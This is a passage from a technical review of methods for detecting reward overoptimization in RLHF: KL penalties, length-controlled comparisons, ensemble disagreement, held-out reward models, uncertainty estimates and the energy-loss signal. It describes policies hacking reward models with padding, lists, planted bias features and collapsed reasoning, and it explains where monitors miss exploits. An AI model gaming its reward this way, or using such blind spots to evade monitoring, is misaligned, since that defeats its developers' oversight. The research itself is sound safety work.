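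If a penalty works like early stopping, a penalty that is too strong should stop the policy before the peak. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, ran a sweep that fits this prediction. Their policy and proxy reward model each had 1.4 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and they deliberately flipped 25% of the preference labels. Without a penalty, the gold score fell late in training. Increasing the coefficient at first made training more stable and improved the result, but coefficients above 0.001 significantly reduced the final gold score. (The sweep served as a baseline for their own reward model, which beat every setting.)

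Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) also found in *A Long Way to Go* that a stronger KL penalty can reduce quality. They raised the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 on three datasets. Simulated labelers, language models prompted to choose between two answers, preferred the resulting policies to the standard ones only 43% to 45% of the time. Even the lower coefficient was 40 times the level at which performance began to decline in Miao and colleagues' experiments. The coefficient sets how many points of reward are deducted per nat of KL divergence, and reward models score on different scales, so a value that works in one project doesn't show what will work in another.

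### Can reward and KL curves reveal the decline?

Bajaj claims that reward and KL curves together give no sign that quality is falling. Bajaj bases this on the results of Gao and colleagues, without running a new experiment, and wrongly describes their gold measure as human preference when it was a reward model.

A developer tracking KL and proxy reward would see both keep rising when gold reward peaks, and Gao and colleagues report no bend in either curve at that point. They also tried to fit a formula to the proxy reward but never found a satisfactory one, so the shape of that curve offers no obvious substitute for gold labels.

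KL contains some information about quality. Within one setup, gold reward depended on KL in a regular way, regardless of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted gold scores up to about 10 nats. But such predictions help only a developer who already has gold labels from a similar run.

Gao and colleagues fitted curves to gold scores, and Miao and colleagues compared penalties. Neither group tested KL as an alarm by choosing a threshold in advance and counting how often it stopped a run that was still improving, so a calibrated KL alarm has no measured false-alarm rate. Such an alarm would also miss any exploit that raises KL only slightly, such as the rare, extreme answers that heavy-tailed errors allow. Wang and colleagues add in their survey that KL combines every change in token probabilities into one number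 and treats them all alike. If a policy goes from using a flattering phrase in one answer in a hundred to using it in every answer, that change adds about 4.6 nats. Making the same change with an equally rare but harmless greeting would add the same amount.

### How much of the reward comes from length

Length is easier to interpret than KL because it points to a specific exploit. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. To measure how much length contributes to reward, Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on WebGPT (questions that call for long answers, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences).

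"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" separates the effect of length on reward from other effects by sorting answers from the starting and trained policies into buckets 20 tokens wide. It computes the difference in average reward between the two policies within each bucket, then averages these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. Suppose short answers earn a reward of 1 and long answers 2, both before and after training, but the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%. Average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8 only because more answers are long, so the gain within every bucket is zero.

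The table gives the results of Singhal and colleagues. The last two columns show how often simulated labelers preferred the trained policy to the starting one.

| Dataset | Average length, before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
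| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. This estimate is unreliable because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few length buckets contained answers from both policies. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the stronger KL penalty, which kept the average length at 120 tokens, and found that 15% of the gain remained at equal length. On Stack, the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit, so length could contribute less to the gain.

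For the last column, they replaced the reward model with a simple function of length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

This reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, with $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. It does not depend on the answer's content. Policies trained on it still did about as well against the starting policy as those trained with a learned reward model.

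### Why longer answers are hard to judge

If the simulated labelers were right, a length alarm would have fired on runs that had improved the answers. But the labelers may favor longer answers, as the reward model does, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. One comparison suggests that the labelers responded to more than the token count. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time.

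The improvement in win rate from length-only training seems to have depended on the KL penalty. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty from the length-only runs on RLCD, average length rose from 98 to 163 tokens and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. They suggest that repetitive padding is unlikely under the starting policy, so the penalty pushes the policy to fill the extra space with more descriptive text. Length grew in both runs, but only the penalized policy clearly improved. A length alarm set between the two averages would have flagged only the unpenalized run, but one could choose that threshold only after seeing the win rates.

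To separate padding from useful detail, a length-controlled comparison needs a measure of quality, so the developer applies the bucket method to gold scores instead of proxy scores. If gold scores have risen among answers of similar length, the policy has improved in some way other than writing more. If they have risen only because more answers fall into longer, higher-scoring buckets, the extra length is useful. If the longer buckets have the same or lower gold scores than the shorter ones, the extra length is padding, even though it raises the proxy score.

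Without gold labels, the developer can still run the comparison on proxy reward, as Singhal and colleagues did. The result shows how much of the reward gain came from length, but not whether readers benefit. It can also make a good policy look bad. If an answer improves by covering a second side effect of a drug, it also gets longer, so the comparison attributes the improvement to length.

Whether length growth signals a drop in quality can depend on how quality is measured. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while judges without them preferred the original model, so an alarm triggered by length growth would be false by the first measure and correct by the second. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance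 declined. Answers that met completeness criteria tended to be longer, make more claims and get lower ratings from the judges without rubrics. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the added length caused the lower ratings.

### Exploits that leave length unchanged

Length growth doesn't help detect an exploit that needs no extra text. In Wang and colleagues' planted-bias experiments, a 4-billion-parameter policy earned a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a particular feature, such as a certain word, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The bonus depended only on that feature, so the policy could earn it by changing a few words.

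Policies learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 training steps. In five of the six, the share of answers with the rewarded feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed layout, which the model had trouble producing even when asked. Policies tended to exploit a bias sooner if it already correlated with good answers early in training. In such cases, the feature first spreads while the answers are still improving, so even a monitor that counted exactly the right words could give a false alarm.

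### Length and entropy on newer models

In recent experiments on reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, some failures involved responses getting shorter. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. They also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. In the two-token example, entropy is 0.69 nats for the starting policy and 0.50 nats for the policy that favors one token more strongly.

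With each of four confidence measures as the reward, average length fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. One measure of entropy fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 over the same steps. In a comparison run that used test cases as the reward, length stayed at about 5,300 tokens and entropy was 0.92. Quality was measured as accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that checks programs by running them. Accuracy peaked at 16.6% at step 30 with one of the confidence rewards and then declined. With another, it had dropped to 9.3% by step 200. The comparison run reached 15.4% at step 100.

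The failing runs differ so much from the healthy one that a threshold on either length or entropy would have separated them by step 100. But these runs are an unusually easy case for entropy, because the reward directly favored lower entropy, which a learned reward model doesn't do. Low entropy also doesn't show that answers are wrong. It means, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* explains, that the model's continuations are predictable to the model, whether or not they are correct. Jin and colleagues found that the shift toward shorter answers could bring gains early in training, so an alarm at the first sign of shrinkage might stop a run that was still improving. They were studying why training fails, and they report no false-alarm rate for length or entropy.

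*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run in which output length rose and then fell. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model to reason about two research ideas and predict which would succeed, rewarding it for the correct answer and the right format. As training neared 24,000 steps, the outputs suddenly became much longer and reward collapsed. Length then dropped to nine tokens and stayed there, while reward recovered to roughly its earlier level. The model had stopped reasoning and was writing only what the reward required.

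After the recovery, the reward curve alone would have looked fine, but the length curve immediately showed that something had changed. The researchers call this a clear case of reward hacking. But the reward came from checking predictions against known outcomes, and by that measure the nine-token answers were about as good as the long ones. The change in length therefore signaled a problem only if the developers wanted the reasoning as well as the prediction.

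## Disagreement among reward models against a synthetic gold reward

Disagreement among reward models might show when a policy has started producing answers unlike those in their training data. Models trained on the same comparisons should score familiar answers similarly, because the comparisons constrain those scores. Scores for unfamiliar answers are less constrained, so they are more likely to differ between models. KL divergence grows with any change in the policy, whereas disagreement should grow only with changes that the reward models score differently from one another.

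### Measuring the spread

A developer first trains several reward models, often five, that differ in some way. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues gave every model the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) also varied the data by training each model on a random half of the comparisons and counting each of those comparisons twice. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the seed for pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from general text.

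All the reward models then score each of the policy's answers. The spread of an answer's scores can be their variance or the gap between their mean and minimum. Averaging this spread over a batch of answers gives one value per checkpoint.

The scores need a common baseline, because training leaves each model free to score a whole topic higher or lower than the others do, which raises the variance even when they all rank the answers identically. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the loss for each pair of answers,

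$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2,$$

with $\eta = 0.01$. It pulls the sum of the two scores toward zero, so no model can drift up or down on a whole topic.

### Two objectives and an example

Coste and colleagues built the spread into the reward in two ways. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the $k$ scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

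$$R_{\mathrm{WCO}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\mathrm{UWO}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i.$$

Here is an invented example with five reward models, three answers to one prompt and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Gold reward | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
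| Good answer | 1 | 1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Exploit that splits the models | 0 | 6.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.20 | −1.10 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 0 | 3.2, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 2.99 |

Training a policy on the mean would favor the splitting exploit over the good answer, because one model overrates the exploit so much. Both conservative objectives reverse that order, and a monitor with almost any sensible threshold on variance would flag the exploit. Neither objective helps against the exploit that all five models overrate. It has the same variance as the good answer, so no variance threshold can separate the two.

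Eisenstein and colleagues give real examples of both kinds. One of their reward models gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, but the rest of the ensemble did not. In another case, every model gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question.

### Disagreement as a penalty

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on its labels, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated the answers. Because human labelers often disagree, the researchers ran the experiments both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped.

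They ran best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL. With 44-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, gold reward eventually fell when they selected answers by the mean score, but not when they used either conservative objective. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

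Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-$n$. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, both conservative objectives reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold reward. With the small penalty, the ensembles still performed close to their best after 10,000 steps. PPO moves the policy much further than best-of-$n$ does, so it may reach answers that all five models overrate. A KL penalty limits that movement whether or not the models disagree.

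These experiments test disagreement as a penalty, so they don't show whether it works as a monitor. They also combine two effects, because averaging over an ensemble improves the reward even if the disagreement is ignored. In best-of-$n$ with 44-million-parameter models and noisy labels, answers chosen by the plain mean beat those chosen by single reward models 57.8% of the time. Answers chosen by the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted objectives did so 58.3% and 58.2% of the time, so averaging accounts for nearly all of the gain.

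Accounting for disagreement among the reward models made more difference under PPO. With 7-million-parameter reward models, the policy trained on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with policies trained on single models, while the uncertainty-weighted policy won 59.0%. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. Disagreement evidently helped identify high-scoring answers to avoid.

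### How the variance moved during training

Coste and colleagues also plotted the variance of the 44-million-parameter ensemble over PPO training. When the policy trained on the mean score, the variance nearly tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5. An ensemble with noisy labels could therefore exceed a threshold chosen for one with clean labels at the first step, so a developer would do better to track growth from the starting value.

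The plot does not include gold reward, so it can't show whether the variance rose faster around the peak in gold reward or climbed steadily from the start. If the variance climbed steadily, it would detect overoptimization no better than a count of training steps.

Under the uncertainty-weighted objective, with noisy labels and $\lambda = 0.1$, the variance among the reward models rose by only about 20%. This could mean the policy kept to answers that the models scored accurately. But this objective did not fully prevent overoptimization in the PPO runs without a KL penalty, so quality may fall somewhat even when the variance stays nearly flat.

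Their results also show why ordinary validation can't replace such a monitor. The five 44-million-parameter models had the same training data and settings, yet some led to overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling and others, including the one with the highest validation loss, did not.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models in an ensemble disagree more when their training diverges at pretraining rather than at fine-tuning. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. Each pretraining ensemble contained five models with different pretraining seeds, while each fine-tuning ensemble contained five models that shared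 the same pretraining but had different fine-tuning seeds.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on validation data. On Reddit summaries, for example, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more in which summaries they selected. When two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 40% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed and 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, compared with about 6% by chance.

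On two of the three tasks, the reward models learned from human preferences, so no gold model had generated the labels. The researchers instead scored the policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data. The table gives its average scores for policies trained as dialogue assistants. Each number comes from a separate run that ended near convergence. A smaller KL coefficient lets the policy move further from its starting point. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

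| Reward used in training | KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, 220 million parameters | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, 220 million | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining ensemble, 220 million | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Single model, 770 million | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, 770 million | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| Pretraining ensemble, 770 million | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.29 |

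With the smallest reward models, the pretraining ensemble's score held up under a weaker penalty than the fine-tuning ensemble's did, but still eventually fell. With the middle size, only the single model's score fell. These policies trained on the mean reward, with no penalty on disagreement, so the differences reflect how well the members' errors cancelled.

Eisenstein and colleagues also measured agreement during training on the summarization task. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries from the policy for each validation prompt and calculated how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell over training, with the largest drop under weak KL penalties. It was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

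This supports the idea that optimization increases disagreement among reward models, but it doesn't connect the change to a peak in quality. Agreement on rankings can also fall harmlessly if the policy settles on one style, because its five summaries may become so close in quality that small differences between the reward models decide the ranking. For 3-billion-parameter single models on the same task, the larger T5 model gave its highest score to the policy with the weakest penalty (1.73, against 1.59 at the next weakest). If agreement had fallen at that size too, an alarm based on it would have been a false one, judging by the T5 model's scores.

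Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues set an alarm threshold on disagreement, so their results include no false-alarm rate and no measure of how long before or after the onset of overoptimization an alarm would occur.

### Hacks that every member rewarded

Even the pretraining ensembles did not prevent some exploits. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After the policy was trained on the ensemble's mean score, about half of its answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Training had greatly amplified the labelers' slight preference for length and copying.

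In another task, reward models trained to check whether a summary followed from a news article pushed the policy toward short summaries with fewer numbers. A summary with fewer specific claims gives a factuality checker fewer to mark as unsupported. Ensembles improved little on single models in this task, and the pretraining seed made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues think all the reward models led the policy to the same simple strategy.

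They attribute the failures to how ensembles represent uncertainty. Members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in their weights change which side an answer falls on. Far from the training data, they may all extrapolate the same trend. If all five learned that somewhat longer summaries are better, they can all give very long ones similarly high scores.

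The evidence for shared errors is mainly that policies trained separately against each member developed similar habits, which is indirect evidence about disagreement. In the dialogue task, lists grew to about half of responses for policies trained against three of the five members. The other two members may have scored lists lower, so some disagreement may have remained. The researchers did not plot the spread of the members' scores on the lists.

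### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving tested whether reward models disagree most where they are most wrong. They trained one reward model on the full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated it as the gold standard. Its predictions gave the exact probability that a simulated labeler would prefer each summary in a pair. They sampled labels from these probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the data. For each pair, they compared the variance of the members' predicted probabilities with the ensemble's error. They measured this error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted preference and the gold model's.

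The rank correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to only 13% of the variation in error. Giving each model a different sample of the comparisons made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model, and the later results on pretraining seeds support that explanation. Gleave and Irving also extrapolate from the slow improvement with ensemble size to suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough.

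The ensemble's predicted probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, so poor predictions overall did not cause the low correlation. When the ensemble was 70% confident in a preference, it was right about 70% of the time. But that confidence reflects both uncertainty that more data could remove and disagreement among people, which more data would not change. If people are evenly split over two summaries, for example, a perfect reward model predicts 50%. Variance among the models is supposed to isolate the uncertainty that more data could remove, but it did so poorly in these experiments.

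The result is mainly evidence against using disagreement to flag individual responses. Averaging disagreement over hundreds of answers at each checkpoint could work better, because it reduces random variation in the signal. It would still miss errors that all the models share, since those errors produce no disagreement. Gleave and Irving also used existing summaries, which no policy had optimized against the ensemble. Correlations could be higher in training if the policy finds answers that the models score differently, or lower if it finds answers that they all overrate.

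Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of reward models on math problems whose answers a program could check. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 grade-school problems, and they scored the solutions with all 31 possible combinations of five reward models. On the 120 test problems, choosing the solution with the highest mean score from all five models found a correct one 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single model (95% interval, 0.3 to 5.8). At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for about 37% of the problems.

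Penalizing disagreement and taking the minimum score each raised the figure from 10.0% to 10.8%, well within the margin of error. As in the best-of-$n$ results of Coste and colleagues, averaging produced a measurable gain and using disagreement added little or nothing. The test covered a single task, and it was hard for all the methods because the small model solved only 3% of the problems in a typical attempt.

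Afrin and Shihab also tried to put an upper limit on the ensemble's error, including the error all members share, using correct answers and a separate reward model as reference measures. With 80 pairs of solutions, the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

Disagreement might still help a developer decide which answers to send to human labelers, but two studies found no clear evidence of this. Gleave and Irving used variance to choose 4,096 comparisons for labeling, and the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection. Afrin and Shihab selected prompts with high disagreement for three rounds of direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Across three seeds, the average gain over random selection was 0.023 points on a held-out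 judge's scale, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

### Watching a held-out reward model

A developer can also score the policy's answers with a second reward model that is not used in training. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2022 by training one reward model on each half of their human comparisons. According to Eisenstein and colleagues' summary, both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point.

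A gap of this kind is weak evidence of overoptimization because it opens as soon as optimization begins. Selecting answers with high scores also selects errors that raise those scores, and the second model shares only some of those errors. In the best-of-$n$ results of Eisenstein and colleagues, the gap is proportionally as large with two candidates as with 64. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its score for the chosen summary was 2.21 points higher than for a single random summary. Under models with other pretraining seeds, the gain was only 1.68 points, or 76% as large. When the model picked the better of two summaries, the gain under the other models was also 76% as large.

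So the gap between the scores grew from 0.15 to 0.53 points, while the held-out model confirmed the same share of the gain. This matches the simplest model of error, in which gold reward never falls. In such a run, any alarm triggered by a widening gap would be false. The held-out score is a better signal, as is the share of each new gain in proxy reward that the held-out model confirms.

If the held-out reward model's score falls while the training score rises, the policy is losing something that the held-out model learned to reward from human comparisons. This is a reason to inspect the answers, but it can be a false alarm, because the held-out model may underrate good answers unlike those it was trained on. A held-out score that keeps rising is less informative, because both models may be rewarding the same mistake.

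How much the models share depends on how the developer builds them. For the best of 64 summaries, the gap was 0.25 points for models with the same pretraining seed as the selecting model and 0.53 for models with other seeds. Because the Anthropic models came from base models with the same pretraining data, Eisenstein and colleagues think the experiment may have understated reward hacking.

Their own evaluation tests a held-out reward model. The larger T5 model was not used to train the policies, but it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models that were. As a second reference, they used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen those comparisons, to judge which answers were better for policies trained against the 3-billion-parameter reward models. PaLM 2's judgments revealed more reward hacking than the T5 scores did, with win rates that fell as KL grew. A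 developer relying on the T5 model could have kept training after the PaLM 2 win rates had begun to fall.

Splitting the data also leaves each reward model with less to train on. Coste and colleagues trained each member of their ensembles on all the available comparisons because models with less data performed worse. A developer could keep the full data set for both models and build the held-out one on a different pretrained model. The models would then differ in their pretraining, but both would still learn any bias in the labels.

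### Cheaper estimates

Keeping five large reward models loaded during PPO takes a lot of memory. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several ways to reduce this. The ensemble members can share a single network, with a separate final scoring layer for each. Alternatively, each member can have a small set of additional weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which was more effective against reward hacking than separate scoring layers in an earlier comparison. A third approach averages the weights of several reward models, but the resulting model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to monitor.

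These savings tend to reduce diversity, because members that share a network also share its pretraining. Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining makes members similar, and Eisenstein and colleagues measured this effect. LoRA ensembles also need a separate score from every member for every answer.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one reward model. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a vector, the last-layer embedding $e$, and multiplies it by a set of learned weights to get the score. They reason that the embedding draws on broad pretraining and should generalize well, whereas the final weights come only from the preference data. Those weights are least reliable in directions that the data rarely cover. The uncertainty is

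$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^{\top} M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over the embeddings of all chosen and rejected answers in the preference data. The constant $\lambda$ makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ depends on the data and on the desired confidence level.

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and $M$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, because most training answers lie along the first direction. With $b = 1$, an answer with embedding $(1, 0)$ has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with embedding $(0, 1)$ has an uncertainty of 0.5. The measure is similar to the Mahalanobis distance, which also scales distance by how much the training data vary in each direction, but it measures from zero instead of from the training average. A developer can compute $M^{-1}$ once before training, so each new answer needs only a small calculation.

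Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the predicted reward is at most $U$ plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and that the gold reward is close to a linear function of the embedding. Because the result is only an upper limit, $U$, like any outlier measure, can cause a false alarm when the policy finds good answers of a new kind. If the embeddings barely distinguish a sound argument from a plausible bad one, $U$ can also be small for both.

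$U$ can flag extreme answers that an ensemble misses. Five models that extrapolate the same trend will agree on such an answer, but $U$ still grows with the answer's distance from the training data. It is less useful for detecting exploits like the lists, which already appeared in 8% of the training answers.

To check the estimate, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with PPO in a synthetic setup with a known gold reward, using Anthropic dialogue data and Reddit summaries. They plotted the uncertainty over training alongside the proxy and gold rewards, which Coste and colleagues had not done with ensemble variance. They also compared the uncertainty with the difference between the two rewards, and concluded that it tracks this difference accurately and signals overoptimization.

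Comparing disagreement with gold reward tests monitoring more directly than the experiments that used disagreement only as a penalty. But the difference between proxy and gold reward can grow from the first step, so a signal can follow it closely without showing when to stop training.

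## Energy loss in the policy's final layer, with hacked responses labelled by GPT-4

Disagreement and uncertainty estimates need something extra from the reward model, such as several copies of it or access to its embeddings. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed energy loss, a signal that comes from the policy and works with any reward model. It uses activations that an ordinary forward pass already produces, so it takes little extra compute. They claim that energy loss rises gradually during reinforcement learning and that an excessive rise indicates reward hacking.

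### Computing energy loss

A language model represents each token by a vector, called a hidden state, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. The energy loss of layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta E_\ell(x) = \lVert h_\ell^{\mathrm{in}}(x)\rVert_1 - \lVert h_\ell^{\mathrm{out}}(x)\rVert_1,$$

where the L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. "Energy" is just a name for this sum. If a layer receives $(4, -3, 2)$ and returns $(3, -1, 1)$, the norms are 9 and 5, so the energy loss is 4.

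Each token in a response needs its own forward pass, and the energy loss of the response is the average over its tokens. If the first token in the example has an energy loss of 4 and the next has an energy loss of 2, the two-token response has an energy loss of 3. Because of the averaging, a longer response does not automatically have a higher energy loss.

A vector's L1 norm depends on both its Euclidean length and how it is spread over its coordinates. The vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have Euclidean length 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5. Energy loss can therefore rise because the output vector gets shorter or because it concentrates on fewer coordinates.

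### Energy loss during PPO

Miao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B with PPO, both as dialogue assistants and as summarizers of Reddit posts. Final-layer energy loss rose gradually in all eight combinations of model and task. Most of the increase came from a fall in the norm of the layer's output.

They also compared individual responses. For dialogue, GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it contained a lot of irrelevant material, refused a harmless request or kept repeating itself. Responses from the trained policies generally had higher energy loss than those from the starting policies, and the increase was larger for hacked responses than for normal ones. This pattern held for all four models on three sets of dialogue prompts.

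The evidence from summarization is weaker. GPT-4 had trouble identifying hacked summaries, so Miao and colleagues used outliers in the latent space of their earlier reward model, InfoRM, as the labels. The result mainly shows that two label-free signals agree, which could happen if both respond to unusual text. Two human annotators checked 200 summaries and agreed with 95% of InfoRM's labels. But Miao and colleagues don't report how many of those summaries were hacked, and if only 5% were, a method that called every summary normal would also score 95%.

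The PPO runs did overoptimize, since their win rates against the starting policy, as judged by GPT-4, fell late in training. But Miao and colleagues plot energy loss only for ordinary PPO and EPPO, a variant that penalizes changes in energy loss. They also trained policies with a KL penalty, which largely avoided the late decline and would have made a good control. If energy loss rose just as much in those runs, it would be a poor sign of overoptimization. They also don't report whether energy loss rose faster, or changed in any other way, when the win rate peaked.

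The study also lacks a control that separates changes in the text from changes in the network. It measures each policy's energy loss on that policy's own responses, so both the text and the weights differ. A developer could also run the trained policy's responses through the starting policy. If energy loss were high there too, the text would be responsible, but if it were high only in the trained policy, the cause would be the new weights, which change in every run. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a different signal, computing a hacking score either from the current policy or from a separate, frozen model that processes the same text.

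### Why the final layer

Miao and colleagues measured energy loss in every layer of three of the models, before and after training, on two sets of prompts. Energy loss increased most clearly and consistently in the final layer. It also increased in some earlier layers, but the patterns there varied more between models and datasets. They hypothesize that the final layer captures richer semantic information because it is closest to the output, but they do not test this.

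The final layer is unusual even without reinforcement learning. Shibata, Yano and colleagues, in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, found that in many open models the hidden state changes direction only slightly in the middle layers and then jumps at or near the last one. The jump grows during pretraining. A layer that already transforms its input so strongly may also show the largest shift after further training, whatever the training rewards. (They measured angles, not L1 norms, so this is only a possible explanation.)

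A batch of difficult or unfamiliar prompts might also raise energy loss without any reward hacking. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* reports that the last hidden state becomes sparser, with its activity concentrated on fewer coordinates, as inputs become less familiar. If the vector's Euclidean length stays the same, its L1 norm falls, as in the example of $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$, and energy loss could rise.

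### From energy loss to relevance

Miao and colleagues support the signal with a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the response. If a policy gives the same response to every prompt, the mutual information is zero. They treat low mutual information as a sign that the policy no longer tailors its responses to the prompt and instead produces whatever the reward model scores highly.

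Let $X$ be the prompt, $Y$ the response, and $H^{\mathrm{in}}$ and $H^{\mathrm{out}}$ the hidden states entering and leaving a layer. The argument has four steps:

1. The prompt affects the response only through these hidden states. Information cannot increase along such a chain, so $I(X;Y) \le I(H^{\mathrm{in}};H^{\mathrm{out}})$.
2. The layer is a fixed function, so its input determines its output exactly. The proof then bounds $I(H^{\mathrm{in}};H^{\mathrm{out}})$ by the average of $-\log q(H^{\mathrm{out}})$, where $q$ is a distribution chosen to approximate that of the outputs.
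3. Miao and colleagues assume that $q$ is a normal curve in the L1 norm of the output, centered on the average norm, with variance $\sigma^2$.
4. They substitute this curve for $q$ and replace the average input norm with the norm of each individual input.

The result is

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E(X) + \alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}, \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}\lVert H^{\mathrm{out}}\rVert_1 - \mathbb{E}\lVert H^{\mathrm{in}}\rVert_1.$$

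When the energy loss for a prompt is below $-\alpha$, raising it brings the squared term closer to zero and lowers the bound. Miao and colleagues infer that rising energy loss makes responses less relevant and therefore accompanies reward hacking.

### What the bound leaves open

By definition, $-\alpha$ is the average energy loss, so the expectation in the bound is the variance of energy loss across prompts and does not depend on the average. For example, the bound is the same if three prompts have energy losses of 10, 20 and 30 before training and 110, 120 and 130 afterwards. The training curves show a general rise in energy loss, which the theorem therefore does not address.

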